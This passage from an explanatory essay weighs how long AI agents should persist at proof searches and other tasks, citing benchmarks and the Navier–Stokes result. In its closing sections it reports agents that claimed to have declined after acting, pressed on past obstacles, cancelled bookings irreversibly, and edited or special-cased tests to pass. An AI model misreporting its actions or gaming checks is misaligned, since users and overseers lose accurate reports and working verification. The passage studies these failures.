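The odds fall steadily for both agents, as they did in the worked example, but at different rates. M2F starts with the better odds, but Aristotle's are better from 30 minutes onward. Stopping every run after four hours would lose one of M2F's 143 proofs and nine of Aristotle's 125. Between the fourth and eighth hours, M2F's runs took at least 168 hours in total to find that one proof, while Aristotle's took at most 208 hours to find nine. A four-hour limit would therefore suit M2F much better than Aristotle, even on the same problems.

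The last row probably understates the value of continuing. Forty-two of M2F's runs and 26 of Aristotle's lasted more than eight hours, and all of them counted as failures under the rules, whatever they produced. The figures also come from textbook problems, whereas a research problem may need days of preparation before any proof can appear.

Some very long runs consist of many short searches. *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (2026) describes a system called Aria, which ran for about 380 hours (16 days) and proved all 4,257 lemmas in four core modules of Iris, a framework for verifying software. It averaged about five minutes per lemma. Aria had a limit on the number of attempts at each lemma, which kept a single hopeless lemma from taking up the whole run.

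### The case for persistence

A computation limit based on past successes can stop a search that would have succeeded. Such a limit would have stopped Aletheia before it correctly solved problem 7 of First Proof, which had appeared as an open question in a 2023 book. Feng, Jung and colleagues report that the problem required about ten times as much computation as anything they had seen before. Persistence did not guarantee a correct solution, though, because the solution from the other version of Aletheia passed the verifier despite a critical flaw.

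Better software can also help a model solve problems it otherwise could not. Liu reports that GPT-6 Astra failed to find a new proof of the Hartshorne conjecture, a statement in algebraic geometry, even with expert guidance. When the same model ran inside an agent system called Pharos, it found one in 20 hours without help. An earlier system, Danus, took about five days to solve a combinatorics problem that GPT-5.5 Pro could not solve alone. These examples show that long searches can succeed, but not how often, because Liu worked on the systems and selected the examples.

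In September 2026, about 10,000 OpenAI agents ran a much larger search for 88 hours and proved that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can produce infinite speeds in a finite time under a smooth outside force. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* describes the result as settling one of the six Millennium Prize Problems that were still open. If every agent worked throughout, the search took the equivalent of about a century of work by a single agent.

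Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that the model was new and, according to OpenAI, "significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra". Under a stopping rule based on the problems Astra could solve, the new model might never have started. Developers therefore need to measure the limits again for each model, and sometimes retry problems that an earlier one abandoned.

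OpenAI also had a reason to be optimistic. Axios reports that OpenAI began the effort after its researchers heard rumours that two Millennium Prize problems had been solved. Such a rumour is evidence that a problem is within reach, and a higher starting probability of success justifies a longer search.

Several other conditions favour a long search, and a reliable checker may be the most important. Liu notes that the Navier–Stokes proof came with about 230,000 lines of Lean. With a checker of this kind, wrong attempts use computation but not experts' time. Aletheia and ProofCouncil relied on language models to judge proofs, and both accepted some bad proofs.

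Even a perfect proof checker can't verify that a formal statement means what its author intended. In one draft for CAM-Bench, missing brackets removed the requirement that six points lie on a line. Lean still accepted the statement, so an agent could have spent hours proving the wrong theorem.

Parallel attempts help because they can explore different approaches and shorten the wait. If 10,000 independent attempts each had a one in 10,000 chance of success, at least one would succeed 63 percent of the time. That figure is too high for copies of one model, which tend to make the same mistakes. Parallel attempts also need a good checker to find a correct proof among thousands of failures.

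Visible progress is another reason to continue. Each lemma that Aria proved stayed proved, so its remaining work shrank. ProofCouncil repeatedly patched the proof but got no closer to completing it. Liu warns that in research it is often hard to tell whether a partial result is meaningful. A checked result that the final proof clearly needs is a better sign of progress.

Finally, a search that will probably fail can still be justified if a solution would be valuable enough. OpenAI put the cost of its solution in the "millions of dollars", more than the official $1 million prize, so the company presumably valued the result for other reasons. A $3 million search breaks even at a 30 percent chance of success if a solution is worth $10 million, and at 0.3 percent if it is worth $1 billion. Few users have a problem worth that much, so the Navier–Stokes search is a poor guide to how long a model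 should work on an ordinary request.

Published successes also make persistence look more effective than it is, because failed searches are rarely reported. Axios reports that OpenAI had aimed its new model at all the remaining Millennium problems, but the announced cost was only for the one it solved. OpenAI's October release gives a better idea of the failure rate. According to Liu, it contained 722 manuscripts from about 4,000 attempted problems. Even if every manuscript solved a different problem, more than four in five attempts led to no published manuscript. About half the manuscripts were unverified when they came out, and OpenAI withdrew three within days because of a sign error.

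### Tasks that become impossible midway

Outside mathematics, an agent may discover partway through a task that it can't or shouldn't finish it. *AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on 263 pairs of tasks in simulated settings such as travel booking and file management. The two tasks in each pair differ in a single detail, and the agent should complete one and decline the other. An agent that always acts or always declines scores zero.

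The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, completed the sound task and declined the flawed one in 59.5 percent of pairs. On average, the models completed 81 percent of the sound tasks but declined only 59 percent of the flawed ones. A model that completed the sound task in a pair was no more likely to decline the flawed one.

In 97 of the pairs, the obstacle appeared only after the agent started work, for example when a tool failed or two records conflicted. In 74 percent of the failures on these tasks, the agent saw the obstacle in a tool's output and carried on. Reasoning models do the same when they notice that a question lacks information and answer it anyway.

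An agent's actions can make a later abstention less useful. One request was to cancel a flight and rebook a window seat on the next departure. If the agent checks for a seat first, finds none and stops, the user still has the original flight. Some agents cancelled first and then found they could not rebook, so their honest report of failure came too late to help. Abstaining does the least harm before the first irreversible step, so an agent should check as much as it can before then.

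Liu, Zhang and colleagues also looked at what the agents did on all the tasks they should have declined:

| Behaviour | Share of runs |
|---|---|
| Withheld the action and explained why, or asked for clarification | 59.9% |
| Withheld the action without clearly declining | 17.8% |
| Neither held back nor declined | 19.7% |
| Acted, then claimed to have declined | 2.6% |

A model that stops without explaining why does no direct damage, but the user may not realise the task is unfinished. It is rarer and worse for a model to act and then claim it declined, because this hides a change the user may need to reverse. The researchers generated the tasks and settings automatically, although three human reviewers each judged at least 94 percent of a sample to be well designed. The models tested are also older than the strongest ones now available.

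Coding agents can also avoid admitting failure by cheating. In *ImpossibleBench* (2025), Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini altered the tests for programming tasks so that they contradicted the written instructions. An agent that follows the instructions will fail these tests, so any agent that passes has cheated, for example by editing the tests or adding code that recognises them. The right response is to stop and report the contradiction, but leading models often cheated instead. Some cheated much less when they had an explicit way to pass the task to a person.

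Automatic tests are usually a reason to let an agent keep working. But if the agent can change the tests or exploit their weaknesses, more time also gives it more chances to cheat. Developers who allow long searches should therefore keep the tests out of the agent's control and give it a way to report that the task is impossible.
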